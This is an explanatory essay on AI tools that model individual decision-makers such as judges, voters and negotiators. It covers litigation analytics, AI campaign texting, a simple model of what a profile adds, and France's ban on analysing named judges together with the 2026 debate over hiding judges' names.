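# Using AI to Model Individual Decision-Makers: When Prediction Becomes Manipulation

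## What it means to model a decision-maker

Modeling a decision-maker means using records of a person's past conduct to predict what that person will decide and, often, to work out what would change the decision. The person may be a judge, a voter or the other side in a negotiation. Lawyers, campaign workers and salespeople have long done something like this from memory and hearsay. AI systems can do it from documents and on a large scale. France prohibits the practice when the person is a judge, while American law firms buy products that do it.

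In November 2025 the lawyer Neal Katyal argued before the US Supreme Court against President Trump's tariffs, and the Court ruled 6–3 for his side. Six months later he revealed in a TED Talk that he had prepared with an AI system, built with the legal AI company Harvey from 25 years of the justices' questions and opinions. He said it predicted questions that three of the justices went on to ask, and identified an "escape route" that would let Chief Justice John Roberts vote against the tariffs and still protect the Court as an institution. Bloomberg Government's *Katyal's Boast of AI Role in Tariff Win Draws Swift Blowback* (2026) reported objections from Court watchers. One of them, the law professor Mitu Gulati, found it hard to imagine that oral argument had changed anybody's vote. Greil (2026), a law professor at the University of Texas who builds similar software, pointed out that Katyal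 never said how many questions the system had predicted or what share it got right.

Campaigns take the same kind of interest in voters. In the spring of 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts, which backed the liberal judge Chris Taylor for Wisconsin's supreme court, texted more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. It offered them a "virtual assistant" that would answer questions about Taylor's record. Over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won by a wide margin, but nobody can tell from the result what the chatbot contributed. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) describes how vendors of such bots also record what each voter wants from a representative and use it to shape later messages.

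In Bloomberg Government's *AI Won't Make Negotiators Faster* (2025), corporate lawyer Justin Daniels describes a logistics company that needed a software license from an AI vendor before the holiday shipping season. The vendor's counsel was agreeable on calls but rigid in written drafts. The company's lawyer gave an AI model the earlier correspondence, meeting summaries and list of open issues, and asked where trouble was likely to arise, based on behavior rather than contract terms. According to the model's output, the vendor felt it had already conceded too much and might balk at the next request, however minor. The company's lawyer opened the next call by acknowledging the progress so far instead of raising the hardest issue, and the deal closed on time. Daniels does not name the company, and the deal might have closed on time without the model.

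### The steps

The litigant, the campaign and the buyer all follow roughly the same procedure. They collect evidence of a person's past choices, infer tendencies from it, predict the next choice, select a message or move based on that prediction, then observe the response and update the profile.

The data available for modeling a decision-maker depends on the kind of decision. Judges publish their reasons under their own names. Ballots are secret, so a campaign has to work from substitutes, such as surveys or whatever a voter types to a chatbot. A negotiator leaves emails and marked-up drafts, and perhaps a public career page. The podcast NegoAI describes three software agents that work in sequence. The first cleans up the text of a person's LinkedIn profile, the second derives a psychological profile from it, and the third writes a sales or negotiation strategy. A LinkedIn page is weak evidence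 of someone's psychology, since people write it to impress employers.

Inference is where most of the technical difficulty lies. Greil estimates that 25 years of Supreme Court opinions and transcripts come to about 120 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The public models he surveys can take in somewhere between 200,000 and a million or so at once. The builder of a system like Katyal's therefore has to reduce the archive somehow, and Greil sees three ways to do it:

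- Retrieval keeps the archive in a searchable index and hands the model the passages that most resemble the question at hand.
- Fine-tuning adjusts the model's internal weights on many examples, until its output resembles what the justice would say.
- Pre-computation goes through the archive beforehand and extracts chosen features from every question, so that the model works from those.

The choice of method matters because a tendency is about how often someone does something. A simple retrieval system can find six occasions on which a justice worried about refunds without showing whether six is many. Counting allows that comparison. For example, Greil's own software classified 21% of the questions in the tariffs case as being about statutory text, against 8% for the Court's whole term. With fine-tuning, the user usually cannot trace why the model made a prediction, and so cannot tell a sound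 prediction from a lucky one. Katyal has not explained which method his system used.

Prediction needs a defined target. Greil remarks that software for predicting a justice's questions and software for predicting votes would be quite different products. *Facts & Fictions* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models could simulate a justice's questions. The models were given the facts of a case, the legal question and the transcript up to a certain point, and they generated what a named justice would say next. Human evaluators found the results very realistic. Most models touched on more than 60% of the broad legal issues that the real justices raised, but when the researchers graded for fine detail, even the best model covered at most 41%. The simulated justices were also too agreeable. When an advocate switched sides mid-argument, the models objected less than 10% of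 the time, so a lawyer who rehearsed only against them would face much milder questioning than in court. The models included GPT-4o, which is old by now, and newer ones may do better.

Choosing a message or a move is a separate skill from predicting. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), AI agents bargained over the sale of a car. The agents could accurately identify the other side's priorities, but this did not reliably get them better terms.

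The last step, updating, depends on how often the person responds. A Supreme Court advocate gets one hearing. Katyal says that when Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked a question the system had not predicted, he looked at her, tried to understand her worry and responded to it. A bargaining program can revise its estimate after every turn. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) sets out a Bayesian method for this, which assigns probabilities to what the other side might want and adjusts them based on the numbers in each offer and the remarks that go with them. The method assumes that negotiators mean what they say, which is not true when they bluff.

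### What language models change

Software that predicts the rulings of named judges predates this use of language models. Pre/Dicta began selling such software in 2022, using around 120 data points that include the judge's law school, net worth, and record of rulings when the lawyers come from large firms. Its chief executive said in Axios' *AI tells lawyers how judges are likely to rule* (2023) that the software was right 86% of the time while ignoring the law and the facts entirely, though this is the company's own figure. Ambrogi (2025) still describes the approach as behavioral analytics, in contrast to research into precedent.

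A system of that sort works on data that someone has already arranged in columns, whereas a language model can read the orders, transcripts and emails directly. Above the Law (2025) describes an application from the document-management company NetDocuments that turns a law firm's stored judicial orders into a profile of one judge's procedural habits, reasoning and tendencies on particular kinds of motion. The reviewer, a lawyer, says that doing this by hand would be impractically slow even if the client paid for the hours. He also notes that a firm that has appeared before a judge only once will not get much of a profile.

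Writing to voters individually has also become easier. In 2010, a campaign that knew a million voters individually still could not have written a million letters worth reading. *You like Ike* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports a forecast by Sara Fagen, a consultant whose business is political data and who was a White House political director under George W. Bush. She expects that a campaign will eventually press a button and send 20 million people 20 million different campaigns, though probably not as early as 2028.

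A chatbot can also respond to each objection as a voter raises it, which a leaflet cannot do. The head of Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin assistant, told Javaid that its bots answer within 30 seconds and in any language. In nearly all cases a human still writes the first text, and the AI takes over only if the recipient replies, which most do not. Another vendor, Vector Political, had sent two and a half million texts by July 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or roughly one for every hundred texts, although some lasted for hours. The adaptive part of the technology therefore reaches only a small, self-selected portion of the electorate. More campaigns were trying it by the autumn. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes one congressional candidate who used the chatbots despite being "personally pretty against AI".

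### Predicting, choosing and changing

Three acts tend to run together in discussions of this subject: predicting a decision, choosing who makes it, and changing it.

Prediction alone does not influence the decision-maker. A client who learns that a judge rarely grants a certain motion may decide not to pay for one, and the judge will never know about that choice.

Choosing who decides can also change the result without changing anyone's mind. Lawyers call it forum shopping when a plaintiff picks a favorable court and judge shopping when the plaintiff picks a particular judge. Some divisions of the US federal trial courts have only one judge, so anyone who files there knows who will hear the case. The Texas attorney general's office needed no software to choose one such division when it sued the federal government. It told the judge it had filed there "because of our experience with you",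 Law&Crime reported. The standard remedy is to assign judges at random. The Judicial Conference, the federal judiciary's policy body, has supported this since 1995, according to U.S. Courts. In 2024 the Conference asked for assignment across a whole district in cases that seek a national injunction, but Brookings' *Effort to curb judge-shopping at the federal courts explained* (2024) notes that this recommendation did not bind the district courts. Legal Theory Blog's *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (2026) carries the abstract of a study of challenges to immigration policy under Presidents Biden and Trump. According to the abstract, plaintiffs on both sides shopped for courts, only conservative plaintiffs shopped for judges, and the limited evidence so far suggests that the 2024 policy has curbed neither practice.

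A campaign that finds its existing supporters and gets them to the polls changes who votes more than it changes what anyone thinks of the candidates.

Changing the decision means using the profile to pick the argument, framing or moment most likely to move this person. Philosophers dispute the test for whether this counts as ordinary advocacy or manipulation. Either way, claiming to have changed a decision is a stronger claim than claiming to have predicted one, and it needs its own evidence. In his talk, Katyal displayed the system's questions beside the transcript, which is some evidence of prediction. He then said that he had held a door open and the Chief Justice had walked through it. That is a claim of influence, which matching questions cannot support, and it was the part that offended people. Daniel Epps, a law professor who once clerked at the Court, thought Katyal sounded as though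 he was claiming to have manipulated the justices.

### A group or a person

Much of what vendors sell as personal is based on groups. American campaigns targeted voters by precinct until 2004, when the Bush campaign began using data to predict which voters were supporters and which needed persuading, wherever they lived. The Obama campaign took this further in 2008. But a score based on age, income and neighborhood is an average over similar people, so two voters with the same entries get the same score. A model of one person has to draw on that person's own record. The Wisconsin campaign used both kinds of information. It chose more than a million recipients because they were labeled "undecided", and only those who wrote back gave it information about themselves as individuals.

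Researchers can measure how much knowing the particular judge improves prediction. *The Judge Variable* (2025) trains a separate model on each judge who has enough past decisions and a general model on the pooled rulings of judges with fewer than 300. It then runs the general model on the individual judges' cases too, and the difference between the two scores indicates the improvement. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, also fit one model per judge, and report that small, readable formulas capture most of these judges' decisions. Both designs need a long record, so the group average may be the only option for a new judge or for most voters.

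### What a profile is worth

A small calculation helps show what a profile can and cannot add. Suppose half of judges respond to arguments from the text of a statute, and the other half to arguments from practical consequences. An advocate has time for only one argument, which succeeds 60% of the time if it suits the judge and 30% of the time if it doesn't.

Without a profile, the advocate can only guess which argument will suit the judge. The guess will be right half the time, so the chance of winning is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 45%. If the advocate follows a profile that identifies the judge's kind correctly 70% of the time, the chance rises to 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%, a gain of six percentage points.

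In general, let q be the profile accuracy, which is how often the profile correctly picks the kind of argument that suits the person. Let d be the difference in response, which is how much better the suitable argument works than the other one. If the suitable argument succeeds at rate s, the other succeeds at rate s − d. An advocate with a profile then wins at the rate

q × s + (1 − q) × (s − d) = s − (1 − q) × d

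and an advocate without one at the rate s − d/2. Subtracting the second from the first gives the personalization gain, the extra influence that comes from knowing the person:

**gain = (q − 1/2) × d**

With the numbers above, the gain is 0.2 × 30 = 6 points, and even a perfect profile would add only 15. If q is one half, the profile is no better than the coin and the gain is zero, however much judges differ. If q is below one half, the profile is wrong more often than right and does worse than the coin. If d is zero because everyone responds alike, even a perfect profile adds nothing.

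The formula holds only for this symmetric case. If 80% of judges are of the first kind, an advocate with no profile does best to use the argument that suits those judges, and will win 54% of the time. Following a profile that is right 70% of the time would lower that to 51%. To be useful, a profile has to beat the best general message, which is often harder than beating chance. The example also leaves out the opposing advocate, who may be using the same software.

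The same arithmetic applies to choosing a judge. An advocate who has only the textual argument, but can pick between courts and uses the 70% profile to look for a textual judge, again has a 51% chance of winning. Random assignment of judges would remove that advantage, but it would not change the chances of the other advocate, who fits the argument to the assigned judge.

Evidence that a person's decision can be predicted is not evidence that a tailored approach would change it. A campaign may be able to predict a person's vote from their party registration and be right nearly every time, yet have no message that works better on that voter than on anyone else. In a negotiation, by contrast, the right concession might settle the matter at once, but the buyer may have no idea which one it is.

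## France's ban on profiling judges and the case for prohibition

Since March 2019, it has been a criminal offense in France to use the names in published court decisions to analyze or predict how a particular judge rules. In Verfassungsblog's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019), the legal scholars Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen wrote that no other country had explicitly done this before. French lawmakers had set out to put court decisions online, not to regulate AI, and the ban was a compromise that let the judges' names stay in the decisions.

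### Open court decisions and SupraLegem

In October 2016 the French Parliament passed the Law for a Digital Republic, which committed the courts to publishing their decisions electronically and free of charge. The same year Michaël Benesty, a lawyer and machine-learning specialist, published an analysis of how French judges decided cases about foreigners. According to Langford and Madsen, some judges had rejected almost every request and others very few. Benesty and Anthony Sypniewski also built a free website, SupraLegem, where the public could look at this variation.

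Langford and Madsen call the evidence of bias compelling because the sample was large and the courts distributed the cases at random. Random distribution gives each judge roughly the same mix of strong and weak claims, so a wide gap in rejection rates over many cases has to come from the judges or the panels they sit on. Langford and Madsen describe these as asylum cases, while the judges' unions used a broader term, *droit des étrangers* (the law on foreigners).

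One of the site's two creators, writing as pommedeterresautee in *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, remembers it as a side project for tax work. It was supposed to find decisions that pointed in a particular direction, using machine learning to label each one by topic and by who had won. By this account, nobody was trying to score judges. Lower-court judges saw it differently and sent Benesty many emails. Their union published critical articles, and the press compared the site to Uber, although the site made no money.

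In May 2017 the justice minister asked the law professor Loïc Cadiet to work out how the courts should carry out the 2016 law. According to pommedeterresautee's summary of the hearings, SupraLegem came up repeatedly. One union of administrative judges complained that the site had ranked its members by their rulings on foreigners. The union predicted that people would label judges as "for" or "against" foreigners, ask for the removal of judges they disliked, and draw shaky conclusions from a judge's social media. A different union, the Syndicat de la magistrature, opposed taking judges' names out of published decisions, arguing that magistrates must not hide. Benesty told a public meeting that names added nothing to the kind of search SupraLegem performed. Researchers have since tested this claim about prediction on French custody rulings.

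Cadiet delivered his findings in November 2017, and the Ministère de la Justice published them as *L'open data des décisions de justice* (2017). The whole group agreed on twenty recommendations, but none of these settled what to do about judges' names, because the members could not reach a common position. Cadiet, speaking only for himself, advised caution on that point. Members of Parliament proposed the ban a year later, although Langford and Madsen's statement that the commission "recommended legal reform" could be read to mean that the commission proposed it.

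### How Parliament arrived at the ban

The Senate's 2018 version of the justice bill called for court decisions to be published in a form that prevented any risk of re-identifying judges, court staff or parties. The law committee of the National Assembly, the lower house, wanted to keep judges' names in, according to the Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), the largest union of French judges and prosecutors. Under the committee's text, courts would remove the names of parties and third parties, but would remove judges' names only if publishing them threatened somebody's safety or privacy.

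That left the problem of SupraLegem. On November 3, 2018, Forteza and Belhamiti proposed in *Amendement No CL725* (2018) to publish judges' names and forbid all reuse of them. They argued that judges rule in the name of the French people and so cannot claim privacy for the names on their rulings. But they also thought that judges were already being rated by questionable methods, such as drawing conclusions from a few decisions. They withdrew the amendment, which, taken literally, would have stopped legal publishers from reprinting judgments with the judge's name on them.

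A narrower version followed twelve days later, and the Assembly adopted it. In *Amendement No 1425*, Terlier, Forteza and colleagues (2018) kept the names public but prohibited particular uses of them. They wanted to prevent, for example, claims that one judge is harsher than another or that a judge sides with women more often than with men. Their text became part of Article 33 of Law 2019-222 of March 23, 2019, with one small change of wording.

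### What the sentence forbids

In a slightly free translation, the operative sentence is:

*No one may reuse the identity data of magistrates and members of the court registry with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analyzing, comparing or predicting their professional practices, real or supposed.*

"Identity data" mainly means names. The French term *magistrats* covers public prosecutors as well as judges, and the registry (*greffe*) is the office of court clerks. Langford and Madsen translate the registry's members as "members of the judiciary", which leaves out the clerks. Lawyers are not on the list. Statistics about a whole court or a type of case remain legal because they do not use anyone's identity. Software that predicts a result from the facts without using the decision-maker's identity is also legal.

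In open-data law, "reuse" means putting information that a public body has published to a new use. The ban appears in the two French codes that govern the publication of decisions, one for administrative courts and one for ordinary courts. A lawyer who has argued before the same judge thirty times and remembers how it went is not reusing published data. Langford and Madsen wondered whether police might arrest them for studying French judges who sit on international courts. That seems unlikely, since the codes deal with the decisions of French courts.

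The words "purpose or effect" make the ban much broader than a rule about intentions. If only purpose counted, Benesty could have answered that SupraLegem was for tax research. That defense is much weaker when effect also counts, because a search tool that lets users compare one judge's rulings with another's has the forbidden effect whatever its designer intended.

The ban on evaluating judges covers grades, and the ban on comparing them covers rankings. The ban on predicting covers the sort of product that Pre/Dicta sells to American law firms. The ban on analyzing is the broadest of the four and could cover almost any systematic study of a named judge. Because the law applies to practices "real or supposed," an accurate profile is as illegal as a false one.

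French law prohibits inferring a named judge's tendencies from published decisions, whether or not anyone tries to influence the judge. A French firm that used an AI model to write such a profile would break the law even if it then did nothing with the profile.

The ban's effect on scholarship is less clear. Langford and Madsen believe it criminalizes nearly everything, including ordinary legal commentary that credits a doctrine to a particular judge. Terlier and colleagues described a narrower target, the profiling and ranking of judges with open data, which is very different from writing an essay about one judgment. But the ban makes no exception for researchers or journalists, and a political scientist who calculated rejection rates for named judges would be doing what it prohibits.

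### The penalty

The amendment took its penalties from existing law, although press accounts tend to lead with the five-year prison sentence, often as though Parliament had chosen that figure for people who study judges. It referred to Article 226-18 of the penal code, which punishes the unfair collection of personal data with up to five years in prison and a fine of up to €300,000, and to two other articles that add supplementary penalties. Administrative sanctions under France's 1978 data-protection law can also apply. The five-year maximum therefore covers a range of data offenses, including conduct far worse than publishing a table of judges, but it is still a long sentence for publishing such a table.

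French courts publish judges' names by default and remove one only where publishing it would endanger somebody's safety or privacy. The ban is a separate rule that governs what readers may do with the names that remain. People often mistakenly think that France made its judges anonymous, and McCann FitzGerald's *France Bans Analytics of Judges' Decisions*, a law firm's summary, presents the hiding of names as a consequence of the ban.

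The union submissions and parliamentary papers from 2025 and 2026 that discuss the offense mention no prosecutions. The Union syndicale des magistrats cites no conviction, though it would have had good reason to. Prosecutors may still have used the law, but the union itself seems to regard it as weak. It complains that anyone can combine court decisions with social media data and circulate the results "quite freely", despite the offense. A firm that profiles judges for its own cases would be even harder to catch, because it has no reason to publish anything.

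### The constitutional challenge

Members of the French Parliament can refer a new law to the Constitutional Council before it takes effect. Four groups did so with the 2019 reform, and one group of deputies objected to the ban. They argued that knowing more about how judges rule would make litigants more equal, and that the ban therefore violated equality before the law and the right to a fair trial.

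The Council rejected this in three short paragraphs of decision 2019-778 DC. It reasoned that Parliament had wanted to prevent people from using personal data to profile judges and court staff. Such profiling could lead to pressure on them or to strategies for choosing a court, either of which could distort the working of justice. The Council found that the ban drew no unjustified distinction between litigants and did not upset the balance between the parties to a case, and held that it was constitutional.

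The Council treated prediction as dangerous because it could lead to pressure on judges, which can change a decision, and to court shopping, which can change who makes it. It did not explain why a law against pressure, or stricter rules on where to file, would not have been enough. It accepted the possibility of these harms as sufficient and did not ask for evidence that profiling had caused either one.

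The Council did not discuss whether the ban violated freedom of expression, which the deputies had raised against a different part of Article 33, about copies of judgments. It added only that the sentence containing the ban breached no other constitutional requirement. Its ruling covered that sentence and did not consider whether the five-year maximum penalty was proportionate. Langford and Madsen think the ban fails on both freedom of expression and proportionality under the European Convention on Human Rights.

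### Why judges want it

The case for prohibition comes mostly from judges, whose first argument is that profiling puts pressure on them. In its 2025 submission, the Union syndicale des magistrats describes a presiding judge who gets a reputation as soft or severe because someone has counted the judge's rulings. The next time a lenient ruling is legally correct, the judge knows it will add to the count. Journalists may use such figures, and the union told Cadiet in 2017 that court managers might too, which could affect judges' careers. According to Langford and Madsen, judges also argued that statistics that named them would push each of them toward the average result.

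On this view, the statistics are a problem even when they are accurate, because a judge who departs from the average may be the one who has read the statute properly. The union points out that those who compile such statistics never check whether the rulings were legally correct. A published ranking can also put pressure on every judge in it at once, without anyone tailoring an argument to them or even trying to persuade them.

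The unions offer no data showing that French judges changed their rulings because of SupraLegem or similar tools. Such evidence would now be hard to collect in France. A researcher would have to compare individual judges' rulings before and after their figures were published, which would itself be an offense if the judges' names came from published decisions.

Court shopping also worries the unions. Even where a court assigns judges at random, a litigant who draws an unfavorable one can look for grounds to have that judge removed from the case. The administrative judges told Cadiet that they feared a surge of requests for removal. If profiling is allowed, the party that can afford the best profile gets some say in who decides the case, and the other party may never find out.

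The unions' most technical objection is that figures on individual judges are misleading. French courts often decide in panels, and French judges do not publish dissents, so the presiding judge may have voted against a ruling counted under their name. The unions add that panel membership changes at almost every hearing.

Suppose that one presiding judge would personally acquit 70% of defendants and another only 30%. Each sits with two colleagues who each acquit half the time, all three vote independently, and the majority wins. The first judge's panels will acquit 60% of defendants and the second's 40%, so a 40-point difference between the judges appears as a 20-point difference between their panels. Short records also add noise. If two presiding judges were exactly alike, and their panels acquitted half of all defendants, published samples of 25 decisions each would still differ by at least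 20 percentage points about one time in five by chance.

Specialization can produce the same kind of error. A judge who hears mainly violent crime will look severe next to one who hears mainly shoplifting. Forteza and Belhamiti cited both small samples and specialized caseloads when explaining their 2018 amendment.

These objections are strong against careless statistics but much weaker against careful ones. If colleagues rotate at random and the record is long, dilution makes the figures understate the differences between presiding judges, so a large gap that remains is probably real. Random assignment of cases removes the problem of specialization. SupraLegem's comparison had a large sample and, if Langford and Madsen are right, random assignment too. French law nevertheless bans careful and careless studies alike, which makes sense only if the main worry is that people will use the figures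 to pressure judges or shop for courts, since accurate figures are more useful for both.

The union's 2025 submission gives considerable space to judges' safety and private lives. After one judge presided over a criminal trial that ended in an acquittal, a parent approached her at her son's school and all but ordered her to justify it. Another judge, who rules on the detention of foreigners, had a similar experience on holiday. Some female judges use their maiden names at work so that nobody connects their children with their rulings. The union also fears organized crime, and points out that a 2025 law against drug trafficking lets prison officers identify themselves by number alone.

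These incidents provide little evidence about profiling. The judge at the school had been named in the press, so neither a ban on analysis nor the removal of names from online decisions would have spared her the encounter. But the incidents do support the idea that judges can be harmed by having their names on rulings, which also makes the fear of pressure easier to believe.

Finally, according to pommedeterresautee, Cadiet's group worried that the public would lose faith in justice if people came to think that results depended on the judge rather than the law. This argument has more force in France than in the United States because a French court issues decisions as one institution, without named dissents, and a table of individual judges contradicts that premise. Critics reply that if results do depend on the judge, the public ought to know.

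### The dispute over names

The 2019 compromise kept the data public but prohibited one use of it. That arrangement is harder to maintain now that anyone with a collection of decisions can ask a language model for analysis that once took a specialist like Benesty. In February 2025 the justice minister asked a working group whether the rules on names still made sense.

The Union syndicale des magistrats told the group that they did not. It asked for the names of all judges and clerks to be removed from decisions published online, in all areas of law and without exception. Its reasons included generative AI and the weakness of the existing remedy, since search engines may still lead to the old version of a decision after a judge wins the right to have a name removed. It cited Luxembourg as a country that already hides such names. In June it and a union of court staff wrote to the justice minister,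 Gérald Darmanin. Their letter, UNSA-SJ et Union syndicale des magistrats' *Suite de la proposition portée par l'UNSA-SJ et l'USM* (2025), reminded him that he had just promised a quick decree to take company directors' home addresses off the trade register, and asked him to act as quickly on their request.

In March 2026 the French government introduced a criminal justice bill in the Senate, mainly to reduce a backlog of serious criminal trials. Article 10 would have removed the names of judges and court staff from decisions published as open data and from copies given to third parties. According to Huyghe, Attal and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement N°359*, the article's aim was to prevent any profiling of judicial staff with generative AI software and to preserve the calm that courts need. The first draft also covered lawyers, but the Senate removed them after part of the profession objected.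 The profession's representatives then told the National Assembly that they did not want lawyers to be the only ones left exposed.

The magistrates' union, the Union syndicale des magistrats (2026), welcomed the article and told the Senate's rapporteurs that names serve no purpose in a system that forbids the profiling of judges, "at least on its face". The argument has some logic, because if nobody may lawfully use a name to study how a judge rules, one of the main reasons for publishing it is gone. But names also have uses that don't involve profiling. A reader may want to know who signed a particular decision, or a litigant may want to check whether the judge had a conflict of interest.

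That was roughly the view of the left-wing party La France insoumise, whose deputies moved to delete the article. In *Amendement N°340*, Coulomme, Abomangoli and colleagues (2026) relied on the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which entitles society to hold every public official to account. They accepted that a court might hide a name for safety in a particular case, but doubted that general anonymity would protect anyone, since a judge's name is often easy to find by other means. The point applies to profiling too, because lawyers learn the judge's name in court. A large firm could go on keeping notes on the judges it meets, while outsiders who depend on published decisions would no longer see judges' names.

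The Assembly voted to delete Article 10. Members of the majority that had written the 2018 compromise now disagreed. Jean Terlier, the first signatory of the 2018 amendment that created the ban, signed the proposal to keep Article 10 and extend it to lawyers. Sacha Houlié, who had also signed that amendment but now sat with the Socialists, opposed hiding the names. Instead, he, Christophle and colleagues proposed extending the 2019 ban on profiling to lawyers.

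Because the two chambers had passed different texts, a joint committee of deputies and senators met on July 8 to negotiate a single one. According to *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire* (Bergantz, Margueritte and Vérien, 2026), Anne Bergantz, who spoke for the Assembly, said she supported Article 10 and regretted that it had not won a majority there. She thanked the senators for accepting its deletion so that the rest of the bill could pass. The committee then confirmed the deletion.

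None of the twelve articles in the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi sur la justice criminelle et le respect des victimes* (2026), adopted on July 9, provides for hiding judges' names. The articles were renumbered, and Article 10 now deals with defense lawyers and pretrial detention. The bill became Law 2026-651 of July 23, 2026, as the justice ministry's criminal affairs directorate confirms in *Entrée en vigueur des dispositions pénales de la loi n° 2026-651* (2026). French courts therefore still publish their judges' names by default, and it is still a crime to use those names to work out how the judges rule.

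## The case for allowing it: preparation and public scrutiny

Several American companies sell statistics and predictions about how named judges rule, which French law forbids. Defenders of the practice call it ordinary preparation. Lawyers have always wanted to know whether a judge reads long briefs, forgives late filings or distrusts a certain kind of expert, and they have found out by asking colleagues. Nobody proposes to punish lawyers for remembering such things, so anyone who wants to make it a crime to compile statistics about them needs to explain why.

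Preparation can also help the judge. In SiliconANGLE's *Bench IQ raises $5.3M for AI-based judicial intelligence platform* (2025), Jimoh Ovbiagele, who runs the Toronto company Bench IQ, described a large company whose restructuring plan contained an opt-out clause that needed the judge's approval. Its lawyers used Bench IQ's software to find the criteria this judge had usually required in similar cases, and built their arguments on them. Ovbiagele sells the software, but if his account is accurate, the judge received evidence on the points the judge considered important, which is rational persuasion.

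The scale of software may still change the practice. Software can cover every federal judge and retain all the data it collects, whereas an experienced litigator knows perhaps a few dozen judges, most of them local, and forgets a good deal. It can also cover rulings that were already public but that few people outside the courtroom knew about. LawSites' *Bench IQ, AI Startup Led by Former ROSS Cofounder* (2025) reports Ovbiagele's figure that judges write opinions for 3% of rulings, and that Bench IQ also draws on what judges say from the bench. Ovbiagele told SiliconANGLE that the aim was not to predict outcomes but to help lawyers "shape those outcomes".

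None of this shows that scale does harm. It might, for example, if lawyers all fit their arguments to a judge's past rulings and stopped making the arguments that the judge has rejected, including some that deserve a second hearing. That is a conjecture, and a lawyer who remembers the judge's rulings has the same incentive without AI.

### What American lawyers can buy

The data come mostly from dockets, the running lists of filings and orders that courts keep for each case. A docket shows who filed what and when, but finding out how a motion ended or how much a court awarded often requires reading the documents themselves. LexisNexis' *Get the Big Analytics Picture* describes how its Lex Machina service combines AI with manual review by experts to extract these outcomes. The service does this for all federal district, circuit and bankruptcy courts and more than 100 state courts.

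State trial judges were long harder to study because there were few reported opinions. Above the Law's *Ambitious Effort To Digitize State Trial Court Records Provides Unprecedented Insight* (2022) reported that Trellis, a company that collects state court records, had gathered over 100 million searchable filings from 17 states.

A typical profile shows how often the judge grants each kind of motion. Trellis' *What types of judge analytics are available* describes a display that compares these rates with county and state averages, so a lawyer can see where a judge is unusual. Thomson Reuters' *Use Litigation Analytics* lists the average time a judge takes to rule. The company's Westlaw Edge service also shows which cases a judge tends to cite. When that feature was new, ABA Journal's *Westlaw Edge adds judicial citation analytics* reported that it drew on 8 million federal and 150 million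 state dockets and covered rulings on 23 kinds of motion.

A lawyer can act on statistics about a judge's past rulings. A brief can open with the precedent the judge cites most. If the judge usually takes eight months to rule, the side that needs money sooner has a reason to settle.

Legal analytics products now use language models with these databases in different ways. LexisNexis (2025) describes an assistant in Lex Machina that converts a question, such as how long copyright cases last in Nevada, into search settings and links to the matching statistics. The figures come from the database. Bench IQ uses language models to read past rulings and describe the judge's reasoning, which is harder to check. Anthropic's *Trellis* page offers a connector that lets the chat model Claude look up judge profiles and rulings in Trellis's data and draft motions. A lawyer can therefore profile a judge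 and write an argument for that judge in one conversation.

### How far to trust the figures

In 2019 a group of law librarians compared seven litigation analytics products on federal district court data, using 16 questions from real work. Above the Law's *What Do Law Firms Need To Know About Purchasing Litigation Analytics Products?* (2019) put the number of testers at 27. One question was how many times the law firm Irell & Manella had appeared before Judge Richard Andrews in Delaware. LawSites' *Legal Analytics Products Deliver Widely Divergent Results, Study Shows* (2019) reported that the products gave widely different answers, even though the question has a correct one. The librarians traced part of the problem to PACER, the federal courts' electronic records system, whose data contained typing errors and misleading case-type labels, and when a lawyer changed firms, a product might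 credit old cases to the wrong firm.

The products have changed a lot since then, and the test covered only counting, while newer software tries to read rulings. But a grant rate is one count divided by another, so counting errors affect it too. Legaltech Hub's *Litigation Analytics* still warns that results can vary meaningfully between platforms, depending on their coverage and how they treat missing or mislabeled entries. Bench IQ gave SiliconANGLE no statistics on what its customers gain.

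Even a correct grant rate can mislead, because lawyers respond to it. Once they learn that a judge grants few motions to dismiss, they stop filing the weak ones. The remaining motions are stronger, so the judge's grant rate rises even though the judge's standards have not changed.

Freedom to publish makes such faults easier to find. The librarians were free to run the same query through seven products and report that the answers differed. In France, a librarian who ran that test on named judges' grant rates would risk prosecution.

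### Equal access and court shopping

A large firm that draws an unfamiliar judge can ask its several hundred lawyers who has appeared before that judge, while a lawyer who practices alone has no colleagues to ask. Analytics lets anyone buy that kind of institutional knowledge, and a ban would leave it with the people who already have it.

Sales so far give this argument only partial support. LawSites reported in 2025 that Bench IQ's customers included four of the top five firms on the Am Law 100, a ranking of the largest American law firms. These firms already have the most institutional memory. Bench IQ did not disclose its prices or its total number of customers, so smaller firms may be buying too. The argument is stronger for state courts, where newcomers had little to read and local lawyers' experience counted for more.

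Cheap access for everyone would also mean more court shopping. Suppose plaintiffs can choose between two courts, one that rules for plaintiffs in 70% of similar cases and one that does so in 40%. Plaintiffs who don't know these figures split evenly between the courts and win 55% of the time. A few insiders who know them always choose the first court and win 70% of the time. If every plaintiff can buy the figures, they will all file in the first court and win 70% of the time. The insiders lose their 15-point advantage over other plaintiffs, but defendants as a group lose about 15 percentage points more often than when few plaintiffs knew the figures.

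Vendors advertise their tools for choosing a court. Trellis invites plaintiffs to compare courts' grant rates and speed when deciding where to file, and LexisNexis lists venue selection among the uses of its assistant. Plaintiffs can choose between courts even where each court assigns its judges at random. Defendants can sometimes have a case moved, and some states let a party remove a judge without proving bias. Trellis' *Stop Guessing and See Exactly How State Courts Rule on Motions* promotes the company's judge reports for that decision too. Defendants can therefore offset part of the plaintiffs' advantage, but this adds to the maneuvering over who decides the case.

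The risk of forum shopping does not establish that a ban on analysis is the remedy. In 2025 the French judges' union USM wrote that the risks it had warned of in 2018, including forum shopping, had largely become real. If so, this happened while the ban was in force. A reader commenting on the Verfassungsblog article about the ban defended it as a stopgap, arguing that asylum applicants can influence which judge they get by choosing a district or reversing the order of their names, but thought the proper cure would be better laws and better selection of judges.

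### Rulings as public acts

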